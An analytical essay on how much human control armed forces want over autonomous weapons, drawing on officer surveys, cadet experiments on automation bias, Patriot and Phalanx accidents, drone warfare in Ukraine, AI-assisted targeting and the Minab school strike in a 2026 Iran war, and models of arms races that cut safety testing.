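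Turunen and Keinonen came close to asking officers about predictability when they asked whether forces should refrain from cyber operations "if their consequences are not precisely known". Some officers replied that nobody knows the full consequences of artillery fire either, and that the usual checks on targets and likely civilian harm are enough. Others said it depends on the situation, and that a state fighting for survival should take risks it would avoid when attacking. On this view, an officer can value predictability highly and still give it up when defeat would be worse than a mistake.

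Turunen and Keinonen compare their results with Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt's 2019 survey of cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The Australian cadets also wanted people involved in decisions, and those who understood how an autonomous weapon works tended to trust it more. The surveys used different questions, so they can't show which country's officers trust machines more.

*Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), a study of senior British officers, examines human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's body or mind beyond normal limits. Lushenko cites the study as a sign that his findings may hold in other countries, but it concerns what armed forces may do to their own people, so it is not evidence of what British officers want from autonomous weapons.

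### West Point cadets and machine advice

Surveys can't show whether an operator would catch a machine's mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, can make a human veto worthless. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university.

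Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

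| Share of answers changed | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds with advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI adviser | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human adviser | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians. (The article's summary tables give higher rates, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, without explaining the difference, but the ratio is similar.) Whether the adviser was a machine made almost no difference to the cadets, but they were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested.

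This is behavioural evidence that future officers care about reliability, and it matches the soldiers' requests for test results. But the cadets were trusting a label, since the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Trusting the label is sensible if it is true, but would become dangerous if a department shortened its tests and still described its systems as thoroughly tested.

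Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

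The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, and they conclude that both groups were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They describe the test as covering cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, should produce

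236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

trials with AI advice of any kind. Random advice would contradict the first answer in about half of them, or 262. The analysis contains 516 cadet trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Because the researchers defined following advice as switching, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. If that is what happened, the 44 percent reveals little about distrust. The automation bias count is safer, because nobody can switch to the AI's answer unless it differs from their own.

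Another problem with comparing the two groups is that the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people started using AI chatbots in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. The first point is right about the task, but the experiment also depends on how people regard an AI's advice, which could have changed.

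The difference in skill is more worrying, because cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds and civilians 52 percent. With only two possible answers, 52 percent is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of what looks like automation bias among civilians may have been reasonable. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of ability.

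Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may have produced the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in nationality and earned a small course bonus for taking part. An experiment that trained some cadets before the test and others afterwards would be more informative. The results show that automation bias is not inevitable among military users, but they do not show how an army could reduce it.

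### When advice changes a decision

Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored machine advice. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon. Each watched 12 short videos of a stranger approaching and decided whether to shoot. They were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some videos carried labels like those an object-recognition AI would produce, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the cadets' decisions.

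The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, which may explain why the cadets disregarded them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people would rather rely on their own eyes than on an unfamiliar tool. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Keeping a person in charge of the trigger does not guarantee a high threshold for firing, and the cadets were not always restrained. In one set of videos, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage cadets decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. In the other set, where the stranger carried a gun or a phone, they were right more than 90 percent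 of the time with either object. A correct label did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions.

Other experiments found that AI advice does influence cadets when the decision is morally difficult. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2025), cadets acted as drone operators who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk to bystanders. They worked without AI, with an "Aggressive-AI" and with a "Conservative-AI", and felt less responsible when working with either AI. The experiments did not test which AI the cadets would choose.

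*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examined advice from a familiar partner. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant, a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would result in about six million deaths, and saving all the soldiers in about four million.

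After making an initial choice, each cadet received written advice from a robot or human assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original answer. The dilemma bore little resemblance to any real order. There was also no control group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers partly because they were asked repeatedly. Still, these cadets did not hold their views on civilian deaths very firmly.

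The experiments may conflict less than they appear to. The Australian gunners could look at the stranger's hands and judge for themselves, but the other cadets could not determine by observation how much risk to civilians was acceptable. People may therefore resist a machine's account of what is in front of them more easily than its suggestions about what matters. If an aggressive adviser shifts the values that humans are supposed to supply when setting an engagement threshold, an army could keep a person in charge of every attack and still attack more readily than it intended.

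### Whether anyone asked about initiative

American, Finnish and Australian respondents mostly want people to keep a say over lethal force, and they trust a system more when they have evidence that it works or understand how it works. Few want to exclude machines, and many would accept considerable autonomy in a system that is accurate, well tested and easy to stop. These preferences favour reliable, controllable systems, and the Americans' concern for civilians counts against a low threshold for attacking.

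No study made people choose between a predictable machine and one that improvises to serve a commander's aim. Lushenko varied how much autonomy a system had, but a fully autonomous system can still follow a rigid rule. The Finnish question about unknown consequences concerned cyber operations by people as well as machines. The army's trust questionnaire covered whether a machine could carry out a kill order without micromanagement, which is closer to obedience than to initiative. The soldiers' complaint about poor adaptability comes closest to addressing the choice, but they did not have to say what they would give up for a more adaptable machine.

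Researchers could use a conjoint experiment to ask officers to choose between two drone swarms that arrive after the enemy's tanks have scattered. The first always flies home. The second looks for another way to achieve the commander's purpose and succeeds more often, but on a stated share of missions it does something the commander did not expect. If both swarms were equally precise and killed equally few civilians, the answers would show how many more successes officers need to accept each unexpected action.

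The choice of participants would matter as much as the question. All the military participants in the behavioural experiments were cadets or trainee officers, and they faced no consequences for a wrong answer. None of the studies sampled Ukrainian, Russian, Israeli or Chinese forces. A drone operator who loses several aircraft a day to jamming might give up much more predictability than a war college student would, or might have seen enough malfunctions to reject the second swarm entirely.

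## What use in war shows

What armed forces do in war is better evidence of how much control they want over autonomous systems than what officers say in surveys. Asking for more control in a survey requires no sacrifice, but exercising it in war takes time, lets targets escape and sometimes gets the people exercising it killed. Accidents are especially informative because a force then has to decide whether to trust the machine less, train its crews better or carry on as before.

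### The Patriot and the Vincennes

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, either automatically or with its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied jets, killing all three people on board.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on March 23. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no link to the wider network that tracked friendly aircraft. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and approved the launch. The board found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

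Ten days later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In Paul Scharre's account, the battery was keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution, and an officer ordered them to "ready" but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired. Nobody had approved this launch, unlike the first, but both began with a wrong classification that the crew had little means of checking.

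The batteries also encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the system had misread one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms, nearly a third of all its alarms. In 2005 the board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. But in 2017 John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the accidents for the Army, wrote that crews had trusted the automation too readily and that the Army still relied too much on rote drills.

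The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes made the opposite mistake on July 3, 1988. While fighting Iranian gunboats, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. According to the Navy investigation's narrower account, the system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending one with a military code. The investigators recommended clearer displays, and the Navy later funded research into how crews make decisions under stress.

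The Army's advisers wanted crews to have more control over their machine, and the Navy wanted crews to understand theirs better. Neither service gave up its system. Both responses suggest a demand for predictability. But a human veto guarantees little, since one crew approved a machine's mistake and the other overruled a machine that was right.

### Autonomy that forces leave unused

Forces often use a weapon with less autonomy than it was built to have. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups under a single operator, according to Just Security, but the operator reportedly still approves each attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a chosen target after losing their link to the operator, but operators still flew them by hand until the final dive.

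Other weapons have had much more autonomy for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, searches an area for enemy radars and dives at one that is transmitting, without an operator's approval. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, but it has hit friendly forces by mistake. In 1991 a frigate's Phalanx fired at a cloud of radar decoys that the battleship Missouri had launched, and hit the battleship. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Navies kept the gun because a missile skimming the waves leaves a crew only seconds to respond.

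| Weapon | Who selects the target in normal use | Typical target | Time available | Civilians or friendly forces nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | the gun, with a crew that can stop it | fast objects approaching the ship | seconds | usually few |
| Patriot in 2003 | the system or its crew | missiles and aircraft | a minute or less | many friendly aircraft |
| Harpy | the munition | radars that are transmitting | up to hours | depends on where the radar stands |
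| Altius | the operator | ground targets | usually minutes | often possible |
| Switchblade 600 | the operator | vehicles and positions | usually minutes | often possible |

Lack of time explains why the ship's gun is autonomous, but the Harpy can circle while a person decides. The Harpy's autonomy is easier to explain by its target, since few civilian objects transmit like an air defence radar. Distinguishing a tank from a tractor under a tree with a camera is harder. The Harop, a later Israeli munition, also carries a camera and can attack targets that do not transmit, and its maker put an operator in charge of those attacks.

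The presence of civilians has mattered less consistently. A Harpy cannot detect whether civilians are near the radar it attacks, yet several armed forces have bought it. Its buyers may have judged the radar's signal distinctive enough or accepted the risk.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) similarly argues from experience that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close ground combat among civilians. In 2009, as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan, Ramos authorised fire on a position that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm as hostile. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped that day, provided a person still made the decision.

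This pattern could reflect a preference for control or poor image recognition. Better cameras and software should make it easier to tell which, because a force that held back only for technical reasons should then let the machine choose targets. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, although the Pentagon has not denied doing so. One American project, Whiplash, aims to produce autonomous armed jet skis.

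### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main reason to put guidance software on a small attack drone is that its radio link often fails. A pilot normally steers the drone through its camera, but jammers near the target can cut the picture, and buildings or hills can block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target while the link still works. The software then tracks the target in the image and steers the drone into it.

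Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An attacker would need, on average, fewer than two drones per hit instead of five to ten. A person still selects the target, so the army mainly loses the chance to call off the attack in the last seconds.

Both armies also use fibre-optic drones, which jamming doesn't affect, although the fibre adds weight, limits range and can snag. This suggests a wish for control, since an army that mainly wanted autonomy would have little reason to accept these drawbacks. The evidence is only moderate, however, because fibre may also have been easier to obtain than good software.

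Operation Spiderweb, the drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, is a more informative case. Ukraine's security service smuggled small drones deep into Russia in trucks and launched them at parked bombers. According to Just Security, the drones could correct their course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets by camera, and detonate on impact. Conditions were unusually good for letting the drones choose their own targets, because these were large aircraft of known types on military airfields, few civilians were nearby, and the link might fail at any moment. Ukraine still had operators select the targets on their screens, and used the drones' autonomy as a backup.

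Ukrainian officers have not treated that choice as permanent. In January 2023 Yaroslav Honchar, a lieutenant colonel who co-founded the drone group Aerorozvidka, told the Associated Press that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons, but that this could change. He also argued that people can't process information and decide as quickly as machines. Since then, jamming has given both armies another reason to reconsider.

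### How strong the claims of full autonomy are

Several weapons are reputed to choose people or vehicles as targets without an operator. The evidence is much weaker than the reputation, and most of it concerns what the weapons could do rather than what they have done.

| Claim | Main source | Reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy attacks radars without an operator | its maker and long military use | little, as regards its design | strong |
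| Kargu-2 attacked by itself in Libya in 2020 | a UN panel of experts | ambiguous wording; the maker disputes it | weak |
| Saker Scout attacked by itself in Ukraine in 2023 | its maker | commercial interest; no outside confirmation | weak |
| V2U selects and attacks targets by itself | Ukrainian military intelligence | an enemy's account; little evidence of individual attacks | moderate for ability, weak for frequency |

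The Libyan case rests on one passage by a UN panel, which wrote in 2021 that weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The panel added that convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged", either by larger drones or by such weapons. "Remotely" suggests that someone was operating them. The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anybody.

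The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Saker was in a position to know, but the claim could also help it sell drones to armies that need them to keep working when jammed.

The Russian V2U is the most serious case. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the drone's parts and found a powerful commercial computer and software that navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. It concluded that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself. The hardware makes this plausible, but it does not show how often Russian units use autonomous targeting or what the software accepts as a target. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless and in persuading other countries to restrict exports of the components. If its account is right, Russia lets software make the final choice of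 target on a battlefield where civilians may be present, which Ukraine declined to do even at military airfields.

### The pace of targeting in Iran

The clearest evidence that armed forces want a high tempo comes from a war in which people still approved the strikes. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

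Much of this work went through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It can then suggest which unit should strike a target, from what direction and with which weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it replaced "eight or nine systems". Officers can also ask for targets of a given type, ranked by importance, and get a new list within minutes of a damage report.

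Accounts differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model included in Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but works with other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In the second account, people do more of the selecting, though a list of points to examine still influences what they consider.

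Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". O'Connor reports that by July Cooper was telling Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. The commanders had got the speed they asked for, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

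### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base.

The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late November, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials. Their accounts describe a chain of failures:

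1. American records still listed the site as military. Just Security reports that a preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.
2. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
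3. The Pentagon's target-development platform displayed warnings that staff needed to verify old intelligence again. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
4. Maven included the site among its recommended targets, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess it before the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes both findings to Bloomberg, which linked the specialists' absence partly to staff cuts.

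Officials have mostly blamed people. They told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also cites sources who blame humans. Such errors are older than AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps and databases. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on Minab, but this was his own assessment, not a finding.

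The later reports describe a larger role for the software but do not show that it malfunctioned. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the underlying intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for identifying gaps in it. If the staff did expect this, they misjudged what their own system would do, which is a failure of predictability even if Maven worked as designed. A department that wanted predictable AI would have made sure users knew which checks the software performed and which it left to them.

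A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission found the attack indiscriminate and attributed it to a "reckless failure of target verification", but thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The finding concerns how people verified the target and would apply with or without AI.

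The American response has been slower than after the Patriot accidents. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of a damage assessment pointed to American responsibility within a week. Months later, leaders had still not ordered the standard third stage, a closer review of the intelligence. The delay may be because the strike, unlike the 2003 shoot-downs, killed no allied troops, because the war was still going on, or because the war mattered in an American election.

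### How tempo thins out judgment

A person can approve every strike and still exercise very little judgment over any of them. Kahn and colleagues report that, before the Iran campaign, an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. Suppose that 20 people divide 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift. Each target gets 20 × 12 / 1,000 = 0.24 hours, or about 14 minutes, of one person's attention. With 2,000 people, it would get 24 hours. The staff for the Iran campaign was probably larger than 20, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, so these figures only illustrate how much the human time spent on each target can fall.

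Faster work increases the number of errors in two ways. Let N be the number of proposed targets, e the share that are invalid, and c the share of invalid targets that reviewers catch. The number of wrongful attacks is

N × e × (1 − c)

If software selects 100 targets with an error rate of 2 percent and reviewers catch nine errors in ten, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2. If the software selects 1,000 targets and hurried reviewers catch only half of the errors, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10. Wrongful attacks increase fiftyfold when targets increase tenfold, although the software's error rate has not changed.

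More time would not necessarily have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Extra time would help only if reviewers spent it on an independent check, such as comparing recent satellite photographs with old ones, which the software can also help with. But an officer who has to clear a long list is likely to skip this kind of check, because it is slow and usually confirms the existing record.

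Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such incidents often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up these errors if it merely copies existing tasks. Lewis also said that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features" in AI tools and therefore don't get them. In his account, the safeguards are missing more because of what buyers wanted than because of technical limits. In Katie Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer calls the danger exposed at Minab familiar in semi-autonomous warfare.

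Some witnesses reached the same conclusion, telling Congress in September that formal approval may not be enough to keep people in control as AI shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Losing control isn't inevitable, since the cadets at West Point seldom followed wrong advice from a machine. But the cadets could check the advice against a picture in front of them, and the reviewers of the Minab target apparently did not make such a check.

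Early reports on Lavender, an Israeli targeting program used in Gaza, described operators who had only seconds to consider each name. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders chose a low engagement threshold themselves, and giving operators more time would not have raised it.

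### What forces gave control up for

Where armed forces have let a weapon select its own targets, a person usually could not have done the job, either because a missile was seconds away or because the radio link had failed or was likely to. The Harpy is the main exception, but it attacks radars, which it can identify by the signals they emit. These weapons were also limited to set kinds of target. A Harpy that finds no radar does not attack something else instead, and a Phalanx defends its ship against incoming missiles but does not pursue the launcher.

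This shows demand for weapons that keep working, which is much less than demand for weapons that take initiative. Even the V2U, if it works as Ukraine describes, only searches for objects its software recognises as targets. No public evidence suggests that it reconsiders its mission when circumstances change, or that any army has sent a weapon into battle to do so. Such a weapon could exist in secret, but Ukraine did not take easier steps towards one, such as letting drones choose among parked bombers, when it had a good opportunity.

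The bombing of Iran fits neither explanation. Jamming had not cut the commanders off from the decision, and the school in Minab could not move. A large opening strike has military value because it can destroy launchers and kill enemy commanders before they disperse, but that argument is much weaker for a fixed site. Waiting a day to check the site would have done little harm compared with a wrongful attack, so the engagement threshold should have been high. Egypt Independent reports that, according to two of CNN's sources, senior commanders set the warnings aside for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, those commanders accepted weaker evidence to keep up the pace, and the aggressiveness came from them rather than from the machine.

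## Whether competition and speed erode the demand for control

In Iran, American commanders largely set their own pace. A war between equals would put more pressure on commanders to loosen control, because the side that paused might lose. In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that armed forces have a strong interest in weapons that work, but that rivalry could push them to give up control they would rather keep.

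### Reasons to keep control

The accountability argument starts with the commander's responsibility, which The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* defines as a legal and ethical obligation for everything a unit does or fails to do. A commander who delegates control to a machine remains in command and so takes the blame. If superiors punish commanders for what their weapons do, commanders should refuse weapons whose behaviour they can't predict or stop. The defence magazine War on the Rocks cites American landmines in South Korea as a precedent. Troops keep them in marked and monitored fields, so if a mine hurts the wrong person, investigators can identify who was in charge.

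The argument from accountability assumes that superiors will punish someone, which the slow American response to the Minab strike gives reason to doubt. Commanders also answer for lost battles, so they have a reason to want a faster weapon as well as a more controllable one. And they can often meet their responsibility before launch. NSCAI, a US commission on AI and national security, concluded that the human involvement needed for accountability varies with time pressure and context. Accountability is therefore a better reason to demand predictability than to demand a live veto.

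The argument from accidents appeals to armed forces' self-interest. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures a weapon's danger by the damage it could do before a person corrects it. After each of the Patriot accidents in 2003, the crew could halt the system. Without anyone to stop it, a faulty battery could fire until it ran out of missiles, and so might every other battery with the same software.

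But armed forces tolerate many accidents. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development and killed 30 people. Under schedule pressure, the program had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The Pentagon kept the aircraft. But *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that the US Navy's submarine and nuclear carrier crews have excellent safety records. So armed forces can prevent most accidents with complex machines when they make safety a priority, but they don't always do that. This argument also gives them little reason to worry about accidents that kill only civilians.

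A third argument is that leaders want their orders followed, especially in a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of forces told to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A human crew can adapt to a tense encounter, but an autonomous boat carries out its programmed response even if its government would now prefer a different one. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects leaders to avoid limiting their own options like this, above all with nuclear weapons. But Horowitz also expects a government to take more risks with AI if it doubts that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A state already fighting for survival also has less reason to fear escalation.

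An unreliable weapon is a poor weapon, but a weapon can hit its targets often enough to be useful and still behave in ways its owner did not expect. Buyers can also misjudge a weapon's reliability. Horowitz describes an early period in which people overrate a new technology, followed by a "trust gap" in which they underrate an improved version. In the early period, an army can want reliable weapons and still field unreliable ones. Independent testers could correct the mistake, but the Pentagon now has fewer of them.

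### Reasons control may erode

In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could decide faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre describes the problem as a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer makes the other less safe. Both sides automate to keep up, which leaves them with less control and no lasting advantage.

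The argument assumes that the faster side wins even when its decisions are worse, which is true only in some fights, such as when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. If a drone needs 20 minutes to reach its target and a person needs 30 seconds to approve the attack, removing the person saves about 2 percent of the time. NTI's *Risky Business* quotes Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. Trading programs showed a similar risk in May 2010, when they helped wipe nearly 10 percent off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but war has no equivalent safeguard.

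One way to resist the pressure is to set a minimum time for human decisions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. That minimum is very low, since an officer who took five seconds over each target could approve 720 an hour.

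The war in Ukraine has shown that jamming is a sound reason to expect less control after launch. A weapon that loses its link can't be controlled, but its behavior can still be predictable, and a commander who can't recall a drone has even more reason to want to know what it will do.

The number of machines is a harder problem. If 300 drones each request approval once every ten minutes and a careful check takes one minute, the force needs 30 people to keep up. If it has only three, they can spend six seconds on each request, approve targets in groups, or let the drones decide. The Department of War describes an Army project that would make robots act on a commander's intent, so that operating them doesn't take up most of a soldier's attention. Cheap drones lose much of their appeal if each needs its own crew, so the pressure to loosen human control will probably grow even without a rival.

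Fear of a rival adds to the pressure to loosen control, even if the rival has not dropped its own limits. Horowitz and Scharre observe that the pressure to rush new weapons has been strongest just before and during wars. In the Second World War, Germany diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines and ballistic missiles that did not mature until after the war. Wars between other countries can also create this fear. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars speed up the development of military AI and encourage the great powers to race, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already trade battlefield lessons.

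### A race in which both sides test too little

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. With small changes, the model describes two armed forces that each choose how thoroughly to test a new weapon, from s = 0 (no testing) to s = 1 (full testing).

Each side has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ and which neither side knows in advance. Each side's weapon has a probability s of working. Because testing takes time, the side with the higher c − s fields its weapon first. If that weapon fails, it causes a disaster for both sides, worth 0 to each. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them.

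Suppose that both sides test equally, so each wins half the time. If one side cuts its testing by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than losing, so the side gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/2, because in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its weapon is now less safe. The gain and the loss are equal when

s = μ/(2e)

If this is more than 1, both sides test fully. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both stop at s = 0.5. The table shows how they get there from full testing.

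| Testing by A | Testing by B | Expected payoff to A | Expected payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A gains a little by testing less, B recovers some of its loss by testing less still, and they continue until both have half of what they started with. At that point, neither can improve its position by testing more on its own. Both test less than they would like whenever μ is smaller than 2e, that is, when skipping tests gives a large enough head start and losing hurts enough. If enmity falls to 0.5, or μ doubles to 2, both test fully.

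The model probably exaggerates the problem for most weapons. A drone that fails usually harms its owner's troops or nearby civilians, not both armies. If one side's failure is worth 0.5 to the other instead of 0, both test at about 0.67, because each has less to lose by letting the other rush ahead and fail. Fielding a drone a few months early also rarely decides a war. The model fits better where being first brings a large advantage and a failure would hurt everyone.

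Newer theory suggests that competitors race under some conditions and hold back under others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. If the risk of disaster, the rate of safety progress and the firms' current payoffs are all low, the firms can only race. If all three are high, they can only hold back, and in between either outcome is possible. If the result carries over to states, rivals may race on cheap drones but hold back on nuclear command systems.

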